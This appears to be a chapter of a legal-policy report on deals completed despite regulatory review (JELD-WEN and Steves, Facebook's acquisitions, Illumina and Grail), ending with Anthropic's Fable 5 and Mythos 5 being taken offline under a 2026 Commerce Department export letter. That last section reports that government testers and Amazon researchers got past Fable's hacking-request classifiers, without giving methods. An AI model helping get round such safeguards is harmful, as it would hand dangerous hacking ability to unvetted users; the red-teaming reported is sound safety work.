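The second case concerned doorskins, the two molded panels that enclose the frame and core of most interior doors in American houses. In 2012 three American companies made doorskins. Masonite had 46 percent of the market, JELD-WEN 38 percent and CMI 16 percent. All three also made finished doors, and they sold doorskins to independent door makers, which had no other good source.

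JELD-WEN bought CMI in October 2012. The purchase raised the concentration index by about 1,200 points, from about 3,820 to about 5,000. Under the guidelines then in force, the government presumed harm from an increase of more than 200 points in an already highly concentrated market. The deal included a doorskin factory in Towanda, Pennsylvania, which CMI had acquired in 2002 after the Justice Department sued to block a merger involving the factory's previous owner, Masonite.

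According to Judge Diaz (2021), writing for the federal appeals court in *Steves and Sons, Inc. v. Jeld-Wen, Inc*, JELD-WEN expected antitrust trouble and prepared for it. Before it told the department about the merger in July 2012, it signed long-term supply contracts with three independent door makers, hoping the contracts would make the merger look harmless. The largest of the three was Steves and Sons, a Texas family business about 150 years old. Its contract tied prices to JELD-WEN's costs, and JELD-WEN could end it only with seven years' notice. Steves did not oppose the merger when the department asked about it. The department ended its investigation in September, and the merger closed a month later.

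The protection did not last. JELD-WEN raised its prices to Steves in 2013, 2014 and 2015, although its costs fell each year and the contract required it to pass the savings on. Quality declined too. One of JELD-WEN's investors wrote that a market with only two manufacturers "over time will improve our pricing power". In 2014 JELD-WEN's new chief executive gave notice that the contract would end in September 2021. Masonite announced the same year that it would stop selling doorskins to independent door makers, so Steves could expect to be left without a supplier.

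In December 2015 Steves asked the department to look at the merger again. It did, and in April 2016 it closed that investigation too, without taking action. Steves sued two months later.

A jury found that the merger violated Section 7. It awarded Steves $12.1 million for past losses and $46.4 million for the profits Steves would lose if it went out of business after 2021. The law triples these awards, to $36.4 million and $139.4 million. The trial judge then ordered JELD-WEN to sell the Towanda factory, with the larger award as a fallback in case the sale failed.

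#### The right to ask for a divestiture

Steves could ask for the sale because of the Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *California v. American Stores*. American Stores had bought Lucky Stores, a competing supermarket chain, in 1988. The FTC investigated and accepted a settlement that required the company to sell some stores. California thought this inadequate and sued the day after the FTC gave its final approval.

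The Clayton Act allows anyone threatened with loss from an antitrust violation to seek an injunction. The Supreme Court held that a court may order divestiture under this provision at the request of a state or a private plaintiff, even where a federal agency has reviewed the merger and agreed to a weaker remedy. It rejected American Stores' argument that an injunction could stop a company from doing something but could not break up a completed merger.

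The Court attached conditions that are hard to meet. The plaintiff must face an injury of its own that results from the loss of competition, must not have waited too long to sue, and must satisfy the usual tests for an injunction, including that money would not be an adequate remedy. Private suits seeking divestiture remained rare, and as far as Diaz and his colleagues knew, no court had ordered divestiture in such a suit before *Steves*.

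#### The appeals court's ruling

JELD-WEN wanted to tell the jury that the department had investigated the merger twice without challenging it. The trial judge excluded this evidence, and the appeals court upheld his decision in February 2021. Diaz reasoned that the department may decline to sue for many reasons, including limited resources, so its decision was not evidence that the merger was lawful. Jurors might have mistaken it for a finding of legality, which the department had not made. The department supported this view in its brief to the court.

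The jury heard that Steves had not objected to the merger in 2012, but not that Steves had said so to the Justice Department. This seems a fair compromise, because the statement was useful evidence of what a customer thought at the time, while naming the Department would mainly have led jurors to guess at its opinion. The view that the two investigations had no value at all as evidence is less convincing. An agency that has questioned customers and closed its investigation knows more than one that let the 30-day waiting period expire, even if outsiders cannot tell what it concluded.

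The company also relied on laches, a defense that requires the plaintiff's delay to have been unreasonable and to have harmed the defendant. JELD-WEN argued that waiting nearly four years after a closing to sue was too long in itself. Diaz answered that the delay runs from when the plaintiff could have discovered the facts behind its claim. Steves wanted a divestiture because it might lose its supply of doorskins and collapse. It had no reason to expect that until 2014, since a former JELD-WEN chief executive had called the contract a lifetime deal. After that it looked for other suppliers, studied whether to build a factory, negotiated with JELD-WEN and asked the department for help. The court did not want to penalize a company for trying to avoid a lawsuit.

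Diaz added that if there is a standard deadline for such claims, it is four years from the challenged act, borrowed from the time limit on antitrust claims for damages. Steves had sued after three years and eight months. Because the delay was reasonable, the court did not need to decide whether it had harmed JELD-WEN. The trial judge had thought it had not. The company had kept investing heavily in Towanda even after Steves showed it a draft complaint in September 2015, and it had already earned back what it spent.

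JELD-WEN proposed a gentler remedy, an order to keep supplying Steves at fair prices. Wilson Sonsini describes an earlier case with a similar remedy. Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, a hospital group near Chicago, bought Highland Park Hospital in 2000 after an HSR review, and the FTC sued four years later because prices had risen substantially. The FTC won, but it imposed conduct rules instead of ordering Evanston to sell the hospital. In *Steves* the courts thought that a supply order would help one customer for a limited time and leave the market with two manufacturers. The appeals court therefore upheld the divestiture, but it threw out the $139.4 million award because Steves had not yet lost its supply and might never lose it.

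#### Four more years to sell a factory

The appeals court expected Towanda to attract buyers, since several companies had bid for CMI in 2012, when business was bad. It saw some merit in JELD-WEN's complaint that nobody had checked whether buyers existed, but did not think the trial judge had to check. The complaint turned out to be reasonable. The auction lasted several years and had several failed rounds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States of America as Amicus Curiae* (2025). Uncertainty about the litigation drove some bidders away, and the eventual buyer, the wood products company Woodgrain, ended up offering substantially less than it had at first.

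Meanwhile, Steves was using its damages to build its own doorskin factory. JELD-WEN argued that this made the divestiture pointless. In December 2024 the trial judge refused to cancel the divestiture, because Steves would still have to buy some of its doorskins and the factory would not help the other door makers. JELD-WEN completed the sale for $115 million on January 17, 2025, more than twelve years after the merger and more than six years after the judge first ordered the sale (JELD-WEN, 2025).

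JELD-WEN appealed again. At a hearing in January 2026, the appeals judges questioned whether Steves had to prove its case all over again, according to Law360. JELD-WEN dropped the appeal in April before they ruled, and Woodgrain (2026) announced that its ownership was secure. Dreid (2026) reported in *Jeld-Wen, Steves Close The Door On 10-Year Merger Fight* that the trial court closed the case later that month.

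The forced sale did less damage to JELD-WEN than such sales are supposed to do. The company sold the business for much more than it had paid in 2012, and the factory had made a considerable profit in the years between. But JELD-WEN also had to pay Steves $36.4 million and fund ten years of litigation. The case offers some comfort to a buyer deciding whether to close at risk, but the usual calculation leaves out the risk of a lawsuit from a customer like Steves, whose contract had helped the merger through its first review.

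### Facebook: purchases from 2012 and 2014, a trial in 2025

In April 2012 Facebook agreed to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram, which had 13 employees and no revenue, for about $1 billion. The FTC issued a second request and investigated for several months. In August it closed the investigation without taking action but reserved the right to return to the matter. Facebook completed the purchase in September. In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. The FTC did not challenge that purchase either, and Facebook completed it in October.

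On December 9, 2020, the FTC sued Facebook, and 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam filed a separate suit. Both suits alleged that Facebook had bought two young companies because it feared they would become serious competitors. The plaintiffs quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". They asked the court to consider making Facebook sell both businesses.

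The FTC accused Facebook of illegally maintaining a monopoly, mainly through the two purchases, but did not sue under Section 7. The states made both claims. The FTC's choice mattered later because a monopoly claim requires proof that the company has monopoly power, which a Section 7 claim does not.

#### Why the states were too late and the FTC was not

In June 2021, Judge Boasberg dismissed the states' challenge to Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp under laches, because the states had waited too long to sue. They filed more than eight years after the Instagram purchase and more than six years after the WhatsApp purchase. They were seeking divestiture under the same provision that Steves had used and that California had used in *American Stores*. In applying laches, Boasberg treated the states like private plaintiffs and used the same four-year guideline that Diaz had mentioned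 four months earlier.

The states had no good explanation for the wait. Steves could trace the threat to its business to a notice it received in 2014, but the states were challenging purchases that had made headlines when Facebook announced them. Facebook had also spent those years investing in the two apps and combining them with the rest of its business, so a late divestiture would be disruptive. The states argued that, as sovereign governments protecting the public, they should not lose their case to a defense designed for private disputes. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in April 2023 and upheld the dismissal.

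The FTC had waited just as long, but laches does not normally apply to the federal government. Courts have long held that the public should not lose its rights because federal officials were slow to enforce them. Under Section 18a(i)(1), Facebook also could not rely on the FTC's decisions in 2012 and 2014.

The result is a little odd, because the FTC had less excuse for the delay than the states did. It had examined both purchases before they closed and had the power to demand Facebook's internal documents. But the rule is meant to protect the public rather than the agency.

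Boasberg dismissed the FTC's suit on the same day as the states' case, but for a different reason. The agency had alleged that Facebook held more than 60 percent of its market without explaining how it arrived at the figure. He allowed the FTC to try again, and it filed a more detailed complaint in August 2021. In January 2022 he let the case proceed against the company, which had by then renamed itself Meta.

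#### A ruling about the present market

The trial began in April 2025, almost thirteen years after the FTC first looked at Instagram. The FTC argued that Meta dominated a market it called personal social networking, meaning services that people use to keep up with friends and family. It said Meta's only notable competitors in that market were Snapchat and MeWe, a small network. It excluded TikTok and YouTube, arguing that people go there to watch videos by strangers.

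Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. The FTC had sued under a law that allows an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules the agency enforces. He concluded that the FTC therefore had to prove that Meta had a monopoly now, whether or not it had one in the past.

He then found that the FTC's definition no longer fit the market. Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They mostly watched short videos recommended by an algorithm, much as they would on TikTok. When one app stopped working, many of its users switched to others, including TikTok and YouTube. Once he counted TikTok as a competitor, Meta's share was too small to amount to a monopoly.

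He did not decide whether the purchases had harmed competition when Facebook made them. This is a weakness in the result, though perhaps not in his reasoning. If a company buys its most likely challengers, operates for several years without them, and then faces a new rival, an agency suing for an injunction may have nothing left to stop. The FTC's case might have been stronger in 2016, before TikTok existed outside China. In 2012, it would have had difficulty persuading a judge that a company with 13 employees was an important future competitor.

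The FTC appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington in January 2026.

### What the courts made of the earlier reviews

In none of these cases did a court treat the earlier review as a reason why the merger had to be lawful.

| Case | Earlier review | Time from closing to suit | Effect of the review in court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department v. Parker-Hannifin | Waiting period expired, no second request | 7 months | No ruling, because the parties settled | Sale of Facet |
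| Steves v. JELD-WEN | Two investigations closed without action | 3 years 8 months | Kept from the jury as potentially misleading | Damages and sale of the factory |
| States v. Facebook | FTC let both purchases pass | 6 and 8 years | No bar, but the states had waited too long | Dismissed |
| FTC v. Meta | The same | 6 and 8 years | No bar | Meta won at trial, FTC appealed |

The appeals court in *Steves* went furthest, holding that a jury need not hear about the department's inaction. Section 18a(i)(1) provides only that a review does not bar a later case, which would have left JELD-WEN free to argue that the inaction was evidence in its favor. Similarly, in *American Stores*, California could seek a divestiture even though the FTC had formally approved a settlement.

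The passage of time protected the companies better than the reviews did. After four years without a lawsuit, a buyer has a good argument that a suit by a state or a customer comes too late, unless the plaintiff can point to a threat that emerged later, as Steves did. The buyer has no such argument against the FTC or the Justice Department, but it may benefit if the market changes. The passage of time also hurt JELD-WEN, because Steves used price increases and internal memos from those years as evidence at trial.

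## Illumina and Grail: closing while a European prohibition was in force

Illumina, a San Diego company that makes DNA sequencing machines, bought the cancer-test developer Grail on August 18, 2021, while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission, which enforces the European Union's merger rules, considered Illumina prohibited from closing at that point, whereas no law or order had barred the earlier closings described here. It later fined Illumina about €432 million. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal.

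### The European standstill

Companies whose merger falls under the EU Merger Regulation must notify the European Commission and may not close until it has approved the merger. This rule, in Article 7, is called the standstill obligation. The Commission's *Mergers* (2021) gives two reasons for it: a merger can do lasting damage to a market before the review ends, and the two businesses may be impossible to separate afterward.

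Unlike an American waiting period, which can run out with nothing decided, the European ban lasts as long as the review does, and the Commission needs no court order to keep it in force. (A missed deadline on the Commission's side counts as approval.)

A company that closes anyway risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. The Commission can also order the company to keep the two businesses separate, and to undo the merger if it fails the review. But the standstill covers only mergers the Commission has the power to review, and Illumina said from the start that the Commission had no power to review this one.

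### How the Commission got the case

Illumina had founded Grail and then spun it off, keeping a 12 percent stake. On September 20, 2020, it agreed to buy the company back for $8 billion. Grail was developing Galleri, a blood test meant to detect about 50 kinds of cancer before symptoms appear. The two companies did not compete, but Grail's rivals ran their own tests on Illumina's machines. The concern was that once Illumina owned Grail, it could charge those rivals more or give them worse service.

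The Commission normally reviews a merger only if the companies' turnover is high enough, and Grail had no turnover. The deal was also too small for the merger rules of any European country. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the Commission received a complaint about the deal and invited national authorities to refer it under Article 22 of the regulation. France made the request, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined it. The Commission accepted the case on April 19, 2021, reasoning that Grail's turnover did not reflect its importance to competition.

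This was a new policy. The Commission published guidance on such referrals on March 26, 2021, to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young one that might have become a threat (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2024). Illumina and Grail had signed their contract six months earlier. Illumina asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the referral. When it announced the case, Illumina called the Commission's decision "unprecedented and untimely".

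### The FTC relies on the European ban

The American review had begun with a notification in October 2020 and a second request a month later. On March 30, 2021, the FTC's commissioners voted 4–0 to challenge the merger in an administrative trial, which they set for August 24. The agency also asked a federal court to stop the companies from closing in the meantime. The companies agreed to a temporary restraining order until September 20, and the judge scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 9.

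On May 21, the agency asked the court to dismiss its own request. The FTC's *Plaintiff's Ex Parte Application to Dismiss the Complaint Without Prejudice* (2021) argues that an injunction serves only to keep things as they are, which the European standstill was already doing. The agency had taken the same approach in an earlier merger, Tronox and Cristal, waiting for foreign regulators to approve the deal before going to court. The agency also quoted Grail's own law firm, Latham & Watkins, which had advised in another context that companies cannot close after an Article 22 referral without risking fines.

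The companies had shown signs that they might close anyway. In April the FTC asked them whether the European review prevented them from closing. It asked again in a formal written question and in the discussions that followed, but never got a clear answer. The agency told the court it was assuming that the companies would obey the law wherever they operated. It argued that if they did "attempt to close in violation of EC law", it could return to court and use the evidence it had already gathered. The judge granted the dismissal on June 1, leaving the FTC free to file again.

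That was a serious gap in the FTC's plan, because a court can prevent a closing only before it happens. The agency gave up an order that an American judge could enforce and relied instead on a European rule that the companies were contesting in a European court.

The companies saw the dismissal as a maneuver. In Illumina and GRAIL's *Respondents' Unopposed Motion for Leave to Amend Answer to Add Affirmative Defenses* (2021), they pointed out that the FTC had been in regular contact with the Commission throughout March, so it must have expected the European review when it sued. They argued that dropping the federal case let the FTC avoid an independent judge and keep the dispute in its own tribunal until the deal expired. The FTC had a respectable legal reason for the dismissal, but the companies were right that it deprived them of an early ruling. The dismissal also removed the last American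 obstacle to closing.

### Six days before the trial

Either side could gain the right to terminate the merger contract if the deal had not closed by September 20, 2021, or three months later in some circumstances. The Commission opened an in-depth review on July 22, and by October the deadline for that review was February 4, 2022, after both contract dates.

Illumina closed the merger on August 18, six days before the FTC's trial was due to begin. In its announcement, Illumina argued that the European Commission had no jurisdiction, because Grail had no business in the EU and the deal met no European threshold. It said that if it did not close, "the clock will just run out" before regulators and courts had finished. It also cited a "moral obligation" to secure a full review, since the merger would bring a life-saving test to patients sooner. Grail's chief executive, Hans Bishop, estimated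 that making the test available a year earlier could save 10,000 American lives over nine years. Illumina promised to run Grail as a separate company until the reviews ended and to accept the outcome.

The promise weakens the argument about saving lives, because Illumina could do little to speed up the test while it stayed out of Grail's business. Grail could also have raised money elsewhere. It had been preparing to sell shares to the public when Illumina made its offer, according to the Pavers and Road Builders Benefit Funds' *Verified Amended Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2025), a shareholder's lawsuit against Illumina's directors. The deadline better explains why Illumina closed, though the two companies could have agreed to change the contract that set it, and Grail might have wanted something in return.

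Illumina's directors knew about the standstill. On August 4 they approved spending up to $100 million on up to $300 million of insurance for directors and officers, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Telephonic Rulings of the Court* (2024). Illumina's lawyer later described the merger to that court as "a knowing closing" and "a thoughtful closing", based on the view that the standstill was illegal.

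In its statement on the fine, reprinted in Risk & Compliance's *Illumina and GRAIL fined for implementing their acquisition* (2023), the Commission found that Illumina had weighed a possible fine against the break-up fee it would owe if the deal failed. Illumina had also considered what it could earn from closing even if it later had to give Grail up. The cap on fines made the possible fine easier to estimate. Illumina's turnover in 2020 was about $3 billion, so the maximum fine at that level would have been around $300 million, or 4 percent of the price of Grail. Because the cap depends on the buyer's turnover rather than the value of the deal, the threat of a fine deters least when the purchase is large relative to the buyer.

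### Ownership without control

The Commission reacted within two days. Margrethe Vestager, its head of competition policy, said that "companies must wait for our approval", as quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *US company's takeover sparks EU action* (2021). On October 29 the Commission issued the first order of its kind. It required independent managers to run Grail solely in Grail's interest. The two companies had to deal with each other at arm's length and, with narrow exceptions, could not share confidential information. Illumina had to pay for whatever Grail needed to operate and develop its products, while Grail had to prepare for a future without Illumina. The Commission renewed the order on similar terms a year later.

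The order removed most of the usual advantage of closing first. Illumina had paid for Grail and had to keep funding it, but could neither run the company nor combine the two businesses to save money. This was different from the American cases, where Chicago Bridge, for example, absorbed its competitor's staff and equipment and ran the combined business for years while the FTC litigated.

The General Court upheld the referral in July 2022, and on September 6 the Commission prohibited the merger. It concluded that Illumina would have the ability and incentive to hold back Grail's rivals, and that the commitments Illumina had offered were inadequate. Because the companies had already merged, the Commission ordered Illumina in October 2023 to divest Grail as a working business, though it let Illumina choose the method.

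In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina about €432 million, the legal maximum of 10 percent of turnover, even though it gave the company credit for voluntarily keeping Grail separate. It fined Grail a symbolic €1,000 for its part in the closing. The previous record fine for closing a merger too early was €124.5 million, set in 2018, according to Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023). Illumina called its fine unlawful and disproportionate, but had expected it and had been setting money aside for it for a year, according to Proffitt's *European Commission Levies Record Fines on Illumina, GRAIL Merger* (2023).

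### The FTC's order and the spin-off

The FTC's trial went ahead after the closing. In September 2022 the administrative judge ruled that the merger was lawful. The commissioners reversed that decision 4–0 on March 31, 2023, and ordered Illumina to divest Grail.

Illumina appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which ruled on December 15, 2023. The court found substantial evidence for the FTC's conclusions about harm to competition, but held that the commissioners had used the wrong legal standard to assess an offer Illumina had made in March 2021. Illumina had offered to supply other American cancer-test companies on the same terms as Grail, and the standard determined how completely the offer had to remove the harm. The court agreed with Christine Wilson, who had argued for a different standard in a separate opinion, although she had reached the same result as the other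 commissioners. It canceled the order and sent the case back to the agency. The shareholder complaint wrongly describes this ruling as affirming the FTC's order.

Two days later Illumina announced that it would divest Grail. The Fifth Circuit had just vacated the American order, so only the European order still required the divestiture. The court's view of the evidence probably made further proceedings before the FTC look unpromising.

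Illumina did not find a buyer for Grail. On June 24, 2024, it completed a spin-off, distributing 85.5 percent of Grail's shares to its own shareholders and keeping 14.5 percent. Grail became an independent company listed on Nasdaq.

### The Commission loses its jurisdiction

The Court of Justice ruled for Illumina on September 3, 2024, ten weeks after the spin-off. It held that a country with its own merger rules could not use Article 22 to refer a merger to the Commission if those rules gave the country no power to examine it. The court called the turnover thresholds "an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty" and said companies must be able to work out easily whether they have to notify a deal and to whom. The Commission's policy had made that impossible for a deal like Grail, because any purchase below the thresholds might have turned out to need approval.

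Three days later, the European Commission accepted in its *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024) that it "had no jurisdiction to investigate the Transaction". It withdrew the prohibition, the fine, both orders to keep the companies separate, the order to dispose of Grail and the decision to open the in-depth review. Illumina no longer had to pay the fine, but it had already parted with Grail. The law firm Wilson Sonsini called the outcome a "somewhat pyrrhic victory" in *Illumina/Grail*.

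Grail sued the Commission for compensation on April 1, 2026, according to *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal* (Crofts, 2026). It is asking for €33 million plus interest, according to MLex's *Grail seeks €33m in compensation from EU over Illumina deal*.

### Was Illumina bound to wait?

Illumina can argue that it broke no rule. The standstill applies to mergers under the Merger Regulation, and the Commission had no power to bring this one under it. When a European court annuls a decision, the annulment normally takes effect from the day the decision was made, so the referral is treated as if it never existed. On this argument, Illumina had no duty to wait for the Commission's approval.

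But EU decisions count as valid until a court annuls them or the Commission withdraws them. In August 2021 the referral was in force, and Illumina's court challenge to it was still pending. If companies could ignore the standstill while disputing jurisdiction, the rule would bind only those that chose to accept it. Illumina's confidence was also not a reliable guide at the time, since it lost in the General Court the following year.

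Paul Fioravanti, a judge in Delaware, where Illumina is incorporated, took the second view seriously. In July 2024, seven weeks before the European ruling, he let a shareholder inspect some records about the decision to close. He thought the closing "may be misconduct, even if the EU ultimately determines that it lacked jurisdiction". Under Delaware law, directors may lobby against a law they dislike but may not knowingly have the company break it to make a profit. He compared the case to one in which a Delaware court had ordered a man to leave things as they were while it decided whether it had jurisdiction over him. The state's supreme court held that the lower court could punish him for disobeying the order even if it turned out to lack jurisdiction.

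The comparison is imperfect because the man in that case had defied an order from a neutral judge, while Illumina had defied a ban that followed automatically from the Commission's own claim to jurisdiction. Fioravanti himself was cautious. He did not know whether European courts would reason the same way, and the shareholder needed to show only a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law. Cohen Milstein, the shareholder's law firm, still lists the later suit against the directors as a current case in *Illumina Stockholder Derivative Litigation*.

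No European court has settled the question either. Grail had challenged the first order to keep the companies separate, which rested on the finding that they had breached the standstill. The General Court of the European Union's *Order of the General Court of 13 January 2025* (2025) records that the court closed the case without ruling, because the Commission had withdrawn the order and there was nothing left to decide.

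Illumina's best argument is that, had it waited, it would probably have lost the deal to a review that the Commission had no right to conduct. Even with the extension, its contract would have run out in December 2021, almost three years before the final ruling on jurisdiction. That is a good reason for courts to decide such disputes quickly, or to suspend the ban in the meantime if the challenge looks strong, but a weaker reason for letting the company decide for itself. Illumina did decide for itself, and ended up with no penalty in Europe.

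### What closing early cost

The fine cost Illumina nothing in the end, apart from lawyers' fees and the money it had set aside. The purchase, however, cost roughly $8.5 billion for the 88 percent of Grail that Illumina did not already own. Illumina paid about $3.5 billion in cash and issued 9.8 million shares, worth about $5 billion at the previous day's closing price of $508.65.

The shareholder complaint puts Grail's value at the time of the spin-off at $2.74 billion. At that valuation the 88 percent was worth about $2.4 billion, which went partly to Illumina and mostly to its shareholders. The loss was therefore about

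$8.5 billion − $2.4 billion = $6.1 billion.

This leaves out the legal bills, the extra insurance and the cost of funding Grail for almost three years. It also leaves out the share of Grail's revenue that Illumina promised to pay some of Grail's former owners until 2033. According to the complaint, Illumina still owes these payments even though it no longer controls Grail.

The estimate depends heavily on the value placed on the shares. Illumina's stock fell by more than 80 percent between the closing and the spin-off, so the 9.8 million shares would have been worth only about $1 billion by then, and the loss would be closer to $2 billion. But Illumina could have sold the same shares for $5 billion in August 2021, so the higher figure better measures what it gave up. Illumina recorded write-downs related to Grail of $3.9 billion in 2022 and $0.8 billion in 2023, a total between the two estimates.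 The complaint claims damages of at least $3.6 billion, not counting the fine.

Much of this loss came from an ordinary bad investment. Grail lost value while Illumina owned it, and a buyer with every approval might have lost as much. But the closing made the loss possible, because if Illumina had let the contract expire, it would have paid the break-up fee and kept its cash and shares. The complaint goes much further and alleges that the directors destroyed over $80 billion in market value, attributing the whole fall in the share price to the closing. In a separate federal suit accusing Illumina and Grail of misleading investors, the judge found that the investors had not linked the falls in the share price to the alleged fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illumina, Grail Beat Investor Suit Over Doomed Acquisition* (2025).

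The decision also had consequences for the people who made it. Illumina's chairman, John Thompson, lost his seat in a shareholder vote in May 2023, and its chief executive, Francis deSouza, resigned the following month. Both had left before the Court of Justice ruled that Illumina had been right about jurisdiction.

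## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: AI models ordered offline three days after release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers of the most capable AI models to let the government examine the models before release. A week later, the AI company Anthropic released two such models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days after that, it took both offline because of a Commerce Department order. The department issued the order under its power over exports, which the executive order does not mention.

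### A voluntary review with no waiting period

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to develop that test and design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could then ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

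The 30 days resemble the merger waiting period only in length. They are a maximum, come before release to trusted partners rather than to the public, and are optional for the developer. The order also bars reading the provision as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A developer that takes part gets no legal protection. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and it leaves the agencies' existing powers intact, much as the HSR Act leaves the FTC free to sue after the waiting period expires. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers don't take part or the review is too short.

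### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organizations that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking and other dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

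Fable's classifiers mattered because somebody who could reliably get past them would have had something close to Mythos 5. In one test, based on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 built a working attack in 88.4 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic wrote at the launch that it probably could not completely prevent jailbreaking, which means getting past a model's safeguards, and aimed to make it slow and expensive.

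### Government tests before the release

The UK AI Security Institute ran the best-documented government test. Anthropic gave it early versions of the model to test for hacking abilities, and then the final version of Fable's safeguards. Within a few hours, the institute's testers found a way to get the model to answer single questions about attacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole operation. The institute called these results interim, and testing was "ongoing at time of release", according to the system card.

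The American testing is harder to establish. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers in the weeks before the launch, and that these testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. It did not say how much of this the US government did, or which agency was involved. The system card has separate sections on the British tests but none on American ones.

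People close to Anthropic gave two accounts of how the government responded to the planned release. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), one said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. The source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had told the government the planned date several times and that the government "did not object". In merger terms, approval would be a clearance, while not objecting would be closer to letting the waiting period expire.

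A British review was open on June 9, and Anthropic released Fable 5 without waiting for the final results. The public record does not show whether an American review was open too. The framework in the executive order did not exist yet, and as late as July 9 the Congressional Research Service described "covered frontier model" as a term the agencies still had to define. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that multiple sources told Fox Business the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case. But the officials who criticized the company in that article and in Axios did not mention asking it to postpone the launch.

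On this evidence, the release of Fable 5 is more like Parker-Hannifin's purchase of CLARCOR than 7-Eleven's purchase of Speedway, because the government knew about it beforehand and let it happen, and then someone complained.

### From a complaint to a shutdown

The complaint came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. Jassy told him that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other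 companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

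The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the models, in the United States or abroad, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing what the letter meant, and that Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

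The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Anthropic did think the problem was minor, and said so in its statement that night.

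### An export control on a conversation

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send privately to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world. It was the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

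The letter cited two legal provisions. The first regulates exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second provision before.

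Critics mainly doubt that using an AI model involves an export at all. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, sets out the argument. Under the rules, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export." But people who use Fable 5 type questions and get answers, without ever seeing the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

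The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies do this. The essay responds that engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. This seems right for ordinary users. The department's case is stronger for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, but they were a tiny share of the people affected.

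The letter also went much further than the military-intelligence regulation it cited. That regulation covers a short list of countries, but the order shut out British and Japanese users too. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", and they note that it might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as protected speech.

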